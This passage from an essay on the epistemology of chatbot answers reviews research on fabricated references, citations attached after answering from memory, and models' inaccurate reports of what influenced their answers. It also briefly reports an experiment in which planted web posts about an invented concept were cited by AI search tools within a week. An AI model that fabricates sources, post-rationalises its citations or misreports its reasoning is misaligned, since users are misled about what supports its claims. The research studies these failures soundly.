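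Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied this method to a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of text. An ordinary keyword search was better than the influence method at finding passages that stated the fact. But when they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, the probability of the answer rose more if the influence method had chosen the passage. Some of the passages it chose stated the fact, while others only reinforced common names or the usual kind of answer to that kind of question.

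*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) added a check that earlier work lacked by training one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that seemed to support particular facts. Any fact that only the first model learned must have depended on the missing sentences. For these facts, only 19% of the ten sentences with the highest influence on each answer mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and another 66% mentioned just one. Chang and colleagues found that influence and factual support align more closely in larger models, so the mismatch may be smaller in today's chatbots, but nobody has shown that it disappears.

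Removing the sentences also had less effect than one might expect. The first model had learned about 660 of the facts that Wikipedia covered well, and the second failed on only 261 of them. The second model may have got the rest from sentences that the filter missed, or by picking the most likely candidate. So a model's answer may not come from a single document. "Michio Sugeno" could come from a combination of the booklet, articles about fuzzy sets, and lists of other people's prizes.

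Matching exact words is much faster. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares an answer from one of the Allen Institute for AI's open models with all of that model's training text, about 4.6 trillion tokens. The researchers sorted the text in advance, much like dictionary entries, so the system can go straight to any phrase. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps the most distinctive, and shows documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

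Liu and colleagues warn that a match is neither a cause of the answer nor evidence for it. A match on "Michio Sugeno" would mostly turn up pages about fuzzy sets, and a page containing "Jürgen Schmidhuber won the award" would match a false answer perfectly. Rewording can also hide a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the system did badly on longer code after variables were renamed, because each new name broke up the match. Searching by meaning works better on reworded text, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which describes a model with this kind of search built in, presents the results as a proxy for influence, not a causal account.

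*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) describes a system that searches a model's training text before answering trivia questions. The model is Pythia, which has 12 billion parameters and was trained on public text. For each question, the system retrieves ten passages from that text, and a second copy of the model, trained for the purpose, judges whether any of them contains the answer. If one does, the model answers given that passage. Otherwise, the system replies "I don't know". About 63% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with about 39% for the best methods that relied on memory.

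A user of this system gets a supporting passage from the model's training data, but the answer is no longer a claim from memory. The model may also have learned the fact elsewhere, or not at all. Earlier researchers had treated a question as beyond a model's knowledge unless the model answered it correctly every time. Kusuma and colleagues found that Pythia's training text contained the answers to 94.7% of the questions this rule excluded, so training on a document doesn't guarantee that a model can recall what is in it.

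All of these methods need the training text, and most also need the model's parameters. The companies behind the leading chatbots publish neither, so an ordinary user can't use these methods to trace "Michio Sugeno".

### What a remembered reference is worth to the user

A reference that a model gives from memory adds little support to its claim until the user checks it. When a colleague names a booklet, she has probably seen it, so her reference is some evidence that the claim has support. A model can give the same reference whether or not it ever trained on the booklet. A user who assumes the model has just consulted the booklet is mistaking the second version of the answer for the third.

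The reference does give the user a place to look. If the user finds the booklet and reads Sugeno's name there, the belief is as well supported as if a librarian had recommended the booklet. That support depends only on the booklet's existence and contents, not on how the model came up with the reference. The booklet's role in the model's training matters to someone who wants to correct the model, or who thinks that the user's justification must pass from the IEEE to the user through the model.

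If the user looks for the booklet and finds that it doesn't exist, that discovery is an undercutting defeater. Its effect depends on what the belief was based on. A user who believed the claim only because of the booklet has no reason left to believe it. A user who also knows that the model gets 70% of such questions right can still rely on that figure, but may need to adjust it.

Suppose the model fabricates a reference for 40% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, finding that its reference is fabricated lowers the probability that Sugeno won from 70% to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 61%. If the model fabricated references for only 5% of its right answers, the probability would fall to about 16%. A fabricated reference is therefore much stronger evidence of a wrong answer when the model seldom fabricates references for right ones. If it fabricates them equally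 often for right and wrong answers, the probability stays at 70%. None of the audits above measured these rates, because the researchers scored the references and not the claims.

It can also matter when the user asks for a source. In Naser's tests, no model gave a formal reference in any of 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for one. If a user asks for a source only after getting the answer "Michio Sugeno", the request can't have affected that answer, though a fabricated source may still be a sign that the model knows little about the subject.

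Some claims are about the source itself. If a model writes that a 2019 trial by a named team found a drug to be safe, and there was no such trial, the claim is false. The drug may still be safe, but the user needs some other reason to think so. An invented coauthor does far less harm, because if the trial is real and only the fifth author's name is wrong, the user can still read the paper and see what the trial found.

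## What retrieved sources and citations add

In the third version of the answer, the model names Michio Sugeno and links to the IEEE's booklet, which it fetched and read before replying. Retrieval may make the answer more likely to be true, and it gives the user evidence to check. A system can provide either benefit alone. A chatbot could find the right name by searching but show no link, or it could answer from memory and attach a page it found afterwards.

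### Where the model still relies on its parameters

*CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on how search assistants assign citations, includes the kind of instructions that such products use. The model must search before it first replies, can run up to three searches per turn, and should search again with better queries if the results are insufficient. It must also cite a source for every factual sentence. The instructions leave most of the decisions to the model, and its parameters affect each of them:

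1. **Deciding to search.** Unless the product forces a search, the model has to judge whether it already knows who won. If its parameters strongly favour Schmidhuber, it may answer without looking.
2. **Writing the query.** A model that has learned that the IEEE gives the award can search for the IEEE's list of winners. One that confuses the award with another prize will search for the wrong thing.
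3. **Choosing pages.** A search engine ranks the results, but the model picks which to open and use, partly from what training taught it about different websites.
4. **Reading.** The booklet lists many prizes, and the model has to match Sugeno's name to the right one. Misreadings do happen. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives the example of a summary that said the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. The cited source said that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
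5. **Answering.** The parameters still influence every word of the reply, so the model can fill a gap in the page with something it remembers.
6. **Citing.** The model chooses which source to attach to which sentence, and it can attach one that doesn't support the sentence. Even a page that supports the answer may not be what the answer depended on.

Retrieval replaces the user's trust in the model's recall with trust in the search engine, the people who wrote the page, and the model's ability to read the page. This is usually better, because copying a name from a page is easier for a model than recalling an obscure one.

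Users can't easily judge the choice of pages. Google's AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that appear above its ordinary search results. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites these summaries cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the cited sites averaged 0.73 and the first-page sites 0.61, so the summaries seemed to draw on more credible sites. But *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found a small difference in the other direction for health questions, where the summaries cited more commercial publishers and fewer government and academic sites.

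### How much search improves accuracy

The FACTS benchmark has a search test as well as the closed-book test on which Gemini 3 Pro did well. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results on both tests for 15 models, which all used the same search engine in the search test. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with search | Selective accuracy from memory | Selective accuracy with search |
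|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 77.6% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 64.5% | 73.1% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 75.3% | 63.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 77.7% | 64.3% | 85.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 73.2% | 35.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 49.6% | 87.5% |

Search helped most where recall was poor. From memory, GPT-5 mini declined about two-thirds of the questions and was right on only half of those it answered. With search, its answers were as reliable as Gemini 3 Pro's. Across all 15 models, accuracy on the questions they answered ranged from 18% to 78% from memory and from 67% to 90% with search. So a reliabilist has less need to know which model wrote an answer if they know the chatbot searched.

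The two tests use different questions, though, so the differences between the columns don't exactly measure the effect of search. Each closed-book question can be answered with a single fact that appears on Wikipedia. Many of the search questions take several steps, such as identifying a drug from its database number and then finding when a regulator granted it a special status. The search questions are probably harder to answer from memory, in which case the table understates the benefit of search.

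When Cheng and colleagues built the search test, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search. With search, the same model got 60% of the remaining questions right. Some of that gain could be luck, since a second attempt from memory might also have got a few right. The comparison also can't show how often search turns a right answer into a wrong one, because it leaves out the questions the model got right from memory.

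Search helped much less on questions that replaced a name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for John Lennon. Gemini models of the time got 30% of these right without search and 38% with it. Search is of limited use to a model that doesn't first work out what to look up.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both tests by March 2026, with 85.6% on search and 78.9% from memory, according to Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter on AI benchmarks. As recall improves, search adds less on old facts, such as the winner of a 2010 prize. Search can still find facts that changed after training ended, which a model can't recall.

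Search can also help with facts that were in the training text. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, so they knew which text each model had seen. They then supplied five retrieved passages with each question, either from the model's training text or from text that was new to it, and measured how much probability the model gave to the right answer. For the larger models, passages from the training text produced 72–92% of the improvement that new passages did, so most of the benefit did not depend on the text being new. A model that trained on the IEEE's booklet could still gain a lot from retrieving it. However, the largest of these models had only 3 billion parameters, and a leading chatbot may gain less from retrieving text it trained on.

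### Whether cited pages support the claims

A link gives the user checkable grounds for a correct answer only if the linked page supports that answer. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes an early test from February 2025 by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

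The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. The test is a useful baseline for these tools' ability to find a source, but it didn't measure how often a cited page supports a claim.

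In March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues submitted 55,393 trending searches to Google and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. A language model split these summaries into 98,020 single-fact claims and compared each claim with the pages its summary cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. People rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

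Agnoli and colleagues got a much lower figure for the same product in September 2026. They submitted 3,611 health questions and used a classifier to compare 12,175 statements with the pages cited for them. After correcting for the classifier's errors, they estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of the statements, with a margin of about 12 percentage points. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The summary included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements in the summaries.

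The questions account for some of the difference. About half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sport, while many of the health questions were long and complicated. Xu and colleagues also used a looser standard, counting a claim as supported if any page cited in the summary backed it, and a summary typically cited eight pages. Agnoli and colleagues required support from a page attached to the statement itself. They also judged whole statements, which can fail because of one unsupported detail. The stricter standard is the relevant one for a user who clicks the link beside a sentence.

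Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, also have a mixed record. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two benchmarks of 100 tasks each. On the benchmark of PhD-level research tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On the benchmark drawn from real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The paper also puts the share of fabricated web addresses at 3–13%, and argues that measures of citation support overestimate reliability if they assume the cited pages exist.

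Better sources wouldn't necessarily fix unsupported claims, because a summary can misreport a good newspaper as easily as a bad one. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether the claims matched them.

In the health audit, summaries that were better supported by their citations weren't more accurate either. Agnoli and colleagues graded the summaries against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The scores had almost no correlation with how well the cited pages supported the statements (0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1). Summaries with no citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the model may have answered mostly from its parameters, or that the system may have added citations after writing the answer. The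 web pages may also have been out of date. The researchers can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right.

Finding the right page made a large difference on the FACTS search test because a model had failed to answer those questions from memory. But a model may already know the standard advice about a common illness, in which case a page adds little to its accuracy. The page can still help a reader who doesn't know the advice.

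### How added text can make an answer worse

Anyone can publish a web page, and a search tool may find it within days. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no such effect, possibly because those about the invented concept had no other pages to compete with. Few pages discuss the Rosenblatt Award either, so a false list of its winners could be more dangerous than a false list of Nobel laureates.

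Retrieved pages can also be accurate but lack the answer. The instructions in *CITECHOICE* direct the model to reply on its final turn with the best sources it has, unless none is relevant. Suppose the model finds only a page about the award's history, with no list of winners. The page is relevant, so the model should reply, and it may supply a name from memory and cite the page, which makes the answer look sourced. The instructions call for caveats when the sources are imperfect, but the model has to detect that the page doesn't name the winner.

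A citation can change a model's answers even without the source's text. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim appeared once without a citation and again with a real or fabricated one giving an author, a publication and a year. Another language model then judged whether each response contained a false statement.

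Citations raised every model's overall error rate. The worst combination was a true claim with a fabricated citation, which raised errors by 3 to 22 percentage points compared with true claims without citations. GPT 5.4 mini's error rate on true claims rose from about 18% to 37%. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 16 points. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference.

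Fabricated citations lowered the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini on false claims by 7 to 14 points. They raised those of two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini by up to 5 points, and had almost no effect on DeepSeek V3.2. Khurana and colleagues suggest that a citation may prompt some models to examine a claim more closely. A general tendency to reject cited claims would fit the results for Llama, Claude and GPT better, because these models also rejected more true claims when a citation was present, and closer examination should have reduced both kinds of error.

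The experiment has limited bearing on retrieval, because the models saw no text from the cited works. Half of the citations also came from a different field than the claim, so some suspicion was reasonable. But the results suggest that a user who asks, "According to a 2011 paper, Sugeno won the award. Is that right?" could get a worse answer than one who doesn't mention the paper.

A model should also adjust its confidence to what it reads. In Bayesian terms, evidence *E* supports a claim *H* if P(*H* | *E*) > P(*H*), and counts against it if P(*H* | *E*) < P(*H*). If the evidence is irrelevant, the two probabilities are equal. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o by adding different kinds of evidence to questions and asking for an answer with a confidence. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

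| Evidence supplied | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Relevant and correct | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of the relevant sentences | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Relevant sentences plus some that contradict them | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Conflicting with the correct evidence | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant (taken from another question) | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Good evidence raised both confidence and accuracy and narrowed the gap between them from about 20 points to 7. Even half of the relevant sentences helped. But irrelevant evidence lowered GPT-4o's confidence about as much as conflicting evidence did, though it should have had no effect. Evidence from an entirely different subject lowered confidence less, so passages that are nearly on topic seem to be more distracting.

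The results were worse for GPT-3.5 on maths word problems, where conflicting evidence raised its average confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. Kim and colleagues recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, so if the misleading evidence led the model to change its answer, high confidence in the new one would make sense. This is still bad for the user, because a model that has read a bad page may state a wrong answer with more confidence than before.

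GPT-4o's average confidence stayed above 85% even when the added text was irrelevant to the question, so a user shouldn't take high confidence after a search as a sign that the search found something useful. Both models in the experiment are old, and newer ones may handle poor evidence better.

### Whether an unopened link justifies anything

Few users open the links. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Agnoli and colleagues cite evidence that users rarely check the summaries against their sources. So the typical user of the third version sees "Michio Sugeno" with a link to the booklet and believes the answer without opening the link.

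An access internalist can argue that the link gives this user very little justification. The booklet lists Sugeno as the winner, but the user hasn't read it, so its wording isn't among the user's reasons. The screen would look the same if the linked page named Schmidhuber or didn't mention the award at all. On this view, being able to get evidence doesn't justify a belief without actually having that evidence, just as owning an unread encyclopedia doesn't justify beliefs about its contents.

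The other side can reply that people reasonably trust footnotes they never read. An encyclopedia author has a reason to be careful because any reader can look up a reference and correct a mistake, and if thousands of people read the entry, somebody probably will look it up. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because a model may write an answer for only one person, and if that person doesn't open the link, nobody will. Checks on other answers can still help indirectly if they lead developers to improve the system or let auditors measure how often its citations support its claims.

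An audit can give a user a modest reason to believe a cited claim without opening the link. Suppose the user knows that cited pages support 89% of a system's claims, and that 95% of the supported claims are true. Then at least 0.89 × 0.95, or about 85%, of the claims are true, and more if some of the unsupported ones are also true. With the 56.7% support rate from the health audit and the same 95% truth rate, the minimum is about 54%. An access internalist can accept these audit results as a reason for belief, just as they can accept a plain success rate.

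But this reason comes from the system's record, and the link adds to it only if answers with links are true more often than answers without them, which wasn't the case in the health audit. Agnoli and colleagues also cite a finding that people trust a model's answers more when they include citations, so a user who hasn't seen an audit will probably give an unopened link too much weight. I think the internalist is right that this user doesn't have a justification yet, although the link gives them an easy way to get one.

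A user who opens the link and reads Sugeno's name has the booklet's support for the claim, just as they would after checking a reference the model had remembered correctly. But they still depend on the system's choice of page. The system might have found two conflicting lists of winners and linked to only one. That risk is small when the list comes from the organisation that gives the award, but on a disputed medical question the user would need to look for pages that the system didn't cite.

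## Whether a citation shows what the answer rests on

A user who opens the link and reads Sugeno's name in the IEEE's booklet knows that the citation supports the answer, but not whether the model got the name from the booklet. The reply would look the same if the model had recalled "Michio Sugeno" from training, then looked through the pages it had fetched and linked to one that gave the same name.

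Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. They use the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers from memory and then finds a document to cite. The audits of AI search tools measured only support, so a system could pass them without basing any of its answers on the pages it cites.

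### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Philosophers use "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. The user who had the booklet open but believed in Sugeno's award because his name sounded distinguished did not base that belief on the booklet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes several accounts of this link, with different implications for citations.

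On causal accounts, the reason must cause the belief in the right way. A case from Alvin Plantinga shows why "in the right way" is needed. Someone sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills hot tea on his leg and comes to believe that it hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief but isn't a reason for it. A fetched page could also affect an answer in the wrong way. For example, a line about fuzzy sets might make the model more likely to name Sugeno, even if the line listing his award had no effect.

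On doxastic accounts, a belief rests on a reason if the believer thinks the reason is a good one. A model that recalled Sugeno's name and then judged the booklet to be good evidence would meet this condition, if models can make such judgements. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) also describes a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or drop the belief if they lost that reason. This account suits experiments on models because researchers can remove or alter a page.

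Keith Lehrer's case of a superstitious lawyer shows why the accounts disagree. The lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. He then finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and recognises that it is sound, but only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer thinks the argument can still give the lawyer knowledge. Goldman thinks the lawyer's belief is unjustified because it comes solely from the cards. A model that post-rationalises is much like the lawyer, except that its recall may be far more reliable than the cards.

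### Citations added after the answer

Some systems write the answer first and look for citations in a separate step. Wallat and colleagues count these citations as unfaithful by design. Citations that a model writes together with its answer could be faithful, so the researchers tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to cite retrieved documents. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked again. The phrase alone doesn't support a claim about which penguin is biggest, so a model that cites this passage for the claim is probably just matching words.

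Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked it at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there. The citation changed in this way for 9–15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

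The researchers also measured how often the model cited each passage without the added words. For passages already cited elsewhere in the answer, counting any citation gives a rate of 79–90% with the added words and 100% without them, so the high rate is not evidence of post-rationalisation. Counting only citations for the sentence in question gives 11–20%. Command R+'s 55% also comes from passages already cited elsewhere in the answer, so it warrants some caution.

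Training models to search doesn't seem to make their citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two had about the same rate of unfaithful citations as the original model, and the third had a slightly higher rate. The test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more.

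These experiments show that a citation can change for a bad reason, but they don't show where the answer came from. The model may have read Ledger's name in the right article and then attached the wrong citation number. In that case, the citation was unfaithful even though the answer rested on a retrieved page.

### When the model has already trained on the page

Suppose a system retrieves the IEEE's booklet, which was also in its training text. Reading and recall would both produce "Michio Sugeno", so comparing the answer with the page can't show whether the system read the name or recalled it. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is named after this problem. The problem is probably common, since search engines and training sets cover many of the same web pages.

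Yu and colleagues looked for a difference inside the model instead. They asked a model to continue a passage, once with the source document in its input and once without, and recorded its internal state at the last token in each layer. For layer ℓ they calculated

*s*ₗ = ⟨*h*ₗ(with document) − *h*ₗ(without document), *v*ₗ⟩,

where *h*ₗ is the internal state and *v*ₗ is the direction in which these differences vary most across examples. This reduces each layer to one number, which says how far the document pushed the model in that direction. A simple classifier then used the numbers to predict whether the document had been in the training text.

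They tried this on nine models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, with 250 Wikipedia passages each. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based only on the probability the model assigned to the document's wording scored at most 0.60, and adding measures of the model's output to the classifier made almost no difference. So documents that the classifier labelled as familiar seemed to affect the models' internal states differently, though this barely showed in their output.

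Yu and colleagues' method predicts whether a document was in the training text. They are clear that it doesn't certify which source a particular answer used. A document's presence in the training text only makes recall possible, and the model may still answer by reading the document. The absence of a signal doesn't show that the model relied on the document either, since an unfamiliar document may resemble something the model remembers.

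The labels are also doubtful. The "familiar" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unfamiliar" ones from after February 2018, but the models came out in 2024 and had probably trained on many of the newer articles too. The classifier may therefore have learned to distinguish older articles from newer ones. Most of the signal remained when the passages were matched by topic, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. On another collection of documents, the method did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how that collection was put together.

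### Reading the source of an answer from inside the model

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built a dataset, AttriWiki, in which they knew where each answer came from. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages, picked out names, and used three kinds of prompt to check whether a model could produce each name without the page. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. Each passage ended with a cue that the model was meant to complete with the name.

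If a model could already name Sugeno as the award's winner, it would get a passage about the award with his name deleted. Otherwise, it would get the passage with his name included.

This gave roughly 24,000–27,000 examples for each of three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Brink and colleagues trained probes to tell from the models' activations whether a name came from memory or from the passage. They report macro-F1, which scores each source for both misses and false alarms, then averages the scores for the two sources. A perfect score is 1. Their best probes scored 0.95–0.96 at the last token of the name and 0.92–0.93 at the first token of the answer. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65–0.68, so the wording gave some clues but not enough to explain the probes' scores. A simpler probe was also at least 92% accurate on two other sets of questions without further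 training.

A probe could do well on AttriWiki by detecting whether the answer appears in the input, since it appears there in exactly the examples where the model had to read it. Brink and colleagues tested this with paragraphs that contained the right answer in an unrelated context. The simpler probe's score fell to 0.72 and the more complex one's to 0.54, which is close to chance. The probes therefore seem to rely partly on whether the answer is present.

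That matters most when the model can recall the fact and the page also states it, as with Sugeno and the booklet. In such cases the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the page. Models may well use the page when it contains the answer. But nobody knows the true source in these cases, so the probe's accuracy can't be measured, and a probe that partly detects the answer's presence would tend to credit the page whatever the source. Each model also needs its own probe, and users can't see a commercial chatbot's activations.

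### Changing the page to see whether the answer changes

A researcher can run the counterfactual test without access to the model's activations, by replacing "Michio Sugeno" with "Kazuo Tanaka" everywhere in the retrieved pages and asking the question again. If the model now answers "Kazuo Tanaka", it is following the pages, and if it still answers "Michio Sugeno", it is relying on memory.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran this test on six open models with 800 questions each, and mostly changed dates. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from memory. Among five Qwen models, the rate tended to rise with size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. Leading chatbots remember far more than any of these models, so their rates could be higher. The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of their claims from memory,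 about the same share as for claims that followed the page.

Software that checks whether a page supports a claim couldn't tell the two kinds of claim apart. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That would explain why such a check fails on ordinary pages, but in their test they had removed the remembered date from every page, so a good checker should have noticed the contradiction. The result is therefore evidence about the checkers as much as about the citations.

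The rate also depends on how far the researchers move the date:

| Change to the date | From memory, Qwen2.5-7B | From memory, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A sensible reader would ignore a booklet that dated the award to 1850, because the date is obviously wrong. A model that does the same has processed the page and rejected it, which doesn't show that it would have ignored an accurate page. In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave both the page's date and the date from its memory, and added that the source seemed wrong. The rates also depend on small details of the edit. When Abbas and colleagues first ran the test, they changed the text of the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the rates.

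Removing the page can give the opposite result from changing what it says. Suppose a page says Sugeno won, and a model would answer "Sugeno" from memory but follows any page it reads. If the page is changed to name Tanaka, the model answers "Tanaka", which suggests that the answer depends on the page. If the page is removed, the model still answers "Sugeno", which suggests that it doesn't. Both results are accurate, because the page controls the answer when it is there, but memory would have supplied the same answer without it.

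Philosophers call a belief overdetermined if two reasons cause it and either would have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle. The table still stands without the middle leg, but that doesn't show that the leg was bearing no weight. Likewise, an overdetermined belief rests on both reasons. So a model's citation of the booklet may be faithful even if the model would have named Sugeno without it. *ProvenAI* (2026) sensibly scores the effect of removing a source separately from whether the answer is right and whether the citations match the expected documents.

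### Asking the model what it used

A model could also tell the user which parts of its answer came from memory. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, trained models to do this. In one example, a model has to name the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. It quotes a retrieved document to show that the signing took place in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, then cites its own memory, with a confidence of 0.8, to show that the Dutch capital is Amsterdam. To get confidence scores for training, the researchers had the model write several passages from memory for each question and used the share that contained the right answer as the score.

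After this training, Llama-3.1-70B's confidence in its remembered references had an expected calibration error of 0.09–0.13. Those references supported the sentences they were attached to 82–90% of the time, compared with 54–68% for references to documents. But the model writes both the remembered reference and the sentence, so it can easily make them agree.

A model can also mislabel where a reference came from. Shen and colleagues looked at questions that a model couldn't answer from memory but whose answers were in the documents. The answer appeared in about 5% of the references that the trained Llama-3.1-8B presented as its own knowledge, presumably because the model had taken it from the documents. With prompting alone, the figure was 14%. Their main scores measure whether a reference supports the answer, so they wouldn't detect these false labels.

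In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models what their answers relied on and checked these reports against the removal test. They asked each question with an answer suggested by the user, then four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion and at most once in the four attempts without it.

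Eleven leading models did poorly. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on suggestions that influenced the answer and those that didn't, was between 0.50 (chance) and 0.66. GPT-5.5 credited the suggestion in 55% of cases where it influenced the answer and 23% of cases where it didn't. Most of the others rarely credited it.

The researchers then trained four open models on reports corrected to match the removal test, which raised balanced accuracy to 0.85–0.90. The training covered retrieved passages as well as suggestions. Models trained only on suggestions got worse at reporting other influences.

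A report of this kind would be useful to someone who asks, "I think Sugeno won the Rosenblatt Award. Is that right?" The model's agreement is some extra evidence if it would have named Sugeno anyway, but none if it is repeating the suggestion. However, these reports describe what would happen if the information were missing, not what the model relied on internally, so they leave unresolved the cases where more than one source would have been enough to produce the answer.

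### Whether the cause of the answer matters to the user

A user who reads the booklet has a good reason to believe that Sugeno won, whatever caused the model to name him, and doesn't need to know how the model found the booklet. Similarly, if Lehrer's lawyer presents his sound argument in court, and a juror follows it and believes the client is innocent because of it, the juror's belief is justified even if the juror doesn't know about the cards. Philosophers can still argue about whether the lawyer's own belief is justified.

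The user still depends on the model's choice of page, and post-rationalisation can bias that choice. A model that has settled on Schmidhuber may link to a careless fan page instead of the booklet because the fan page gives the same answer.

Faithfulness matters more for a user who doesn't open the link and assumes that the answer comes from the IEEE. If the model answered from memory, the user is relying on its recall, which may be much less reliable than its reading. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time when it follows a page and 70% when it answers from memory, and that 10% of its cited answers come from memory. Its cited answers are then right about 95% of the time. A reliabilist could be satisfied with that, and a user who knows the 95% figure can rely on it without knowing which answers came from memory. But a user who assumes that every citation is faithful will expect 98%, and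 the gap between expected and actual accuracy could be much larger on obscure questions, where recall is worst.

It can be reasonable to answer first and check afterwards, as people often do when they recall a name and then look it up. If a model recalls "Michio Sugeno", opens the booklet, and would have changed its answer had the booklet named someone else, then its answer rests on the booklet in the dispositional sense, even though the name came from memory. This gives a user who skips the link most of the protection they need. A model that would have kept the name and looked for another page to cite doesn't give the user that protection. The counterfactual test measures this disposition fairly directly, as long as the altered page is believable.

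Faithfulness also affects what a user can conclude about the next answer. Suppose a user opens ten links and finds that all ten pages support the answers. If the system answered from memory and then found pages that agreed, those ten successes mostly show that it has those ten facts in memory. They give the user little reason to think that it reads its sources carefully, or that it will be right about the next question, which may concern a more obscure prize.

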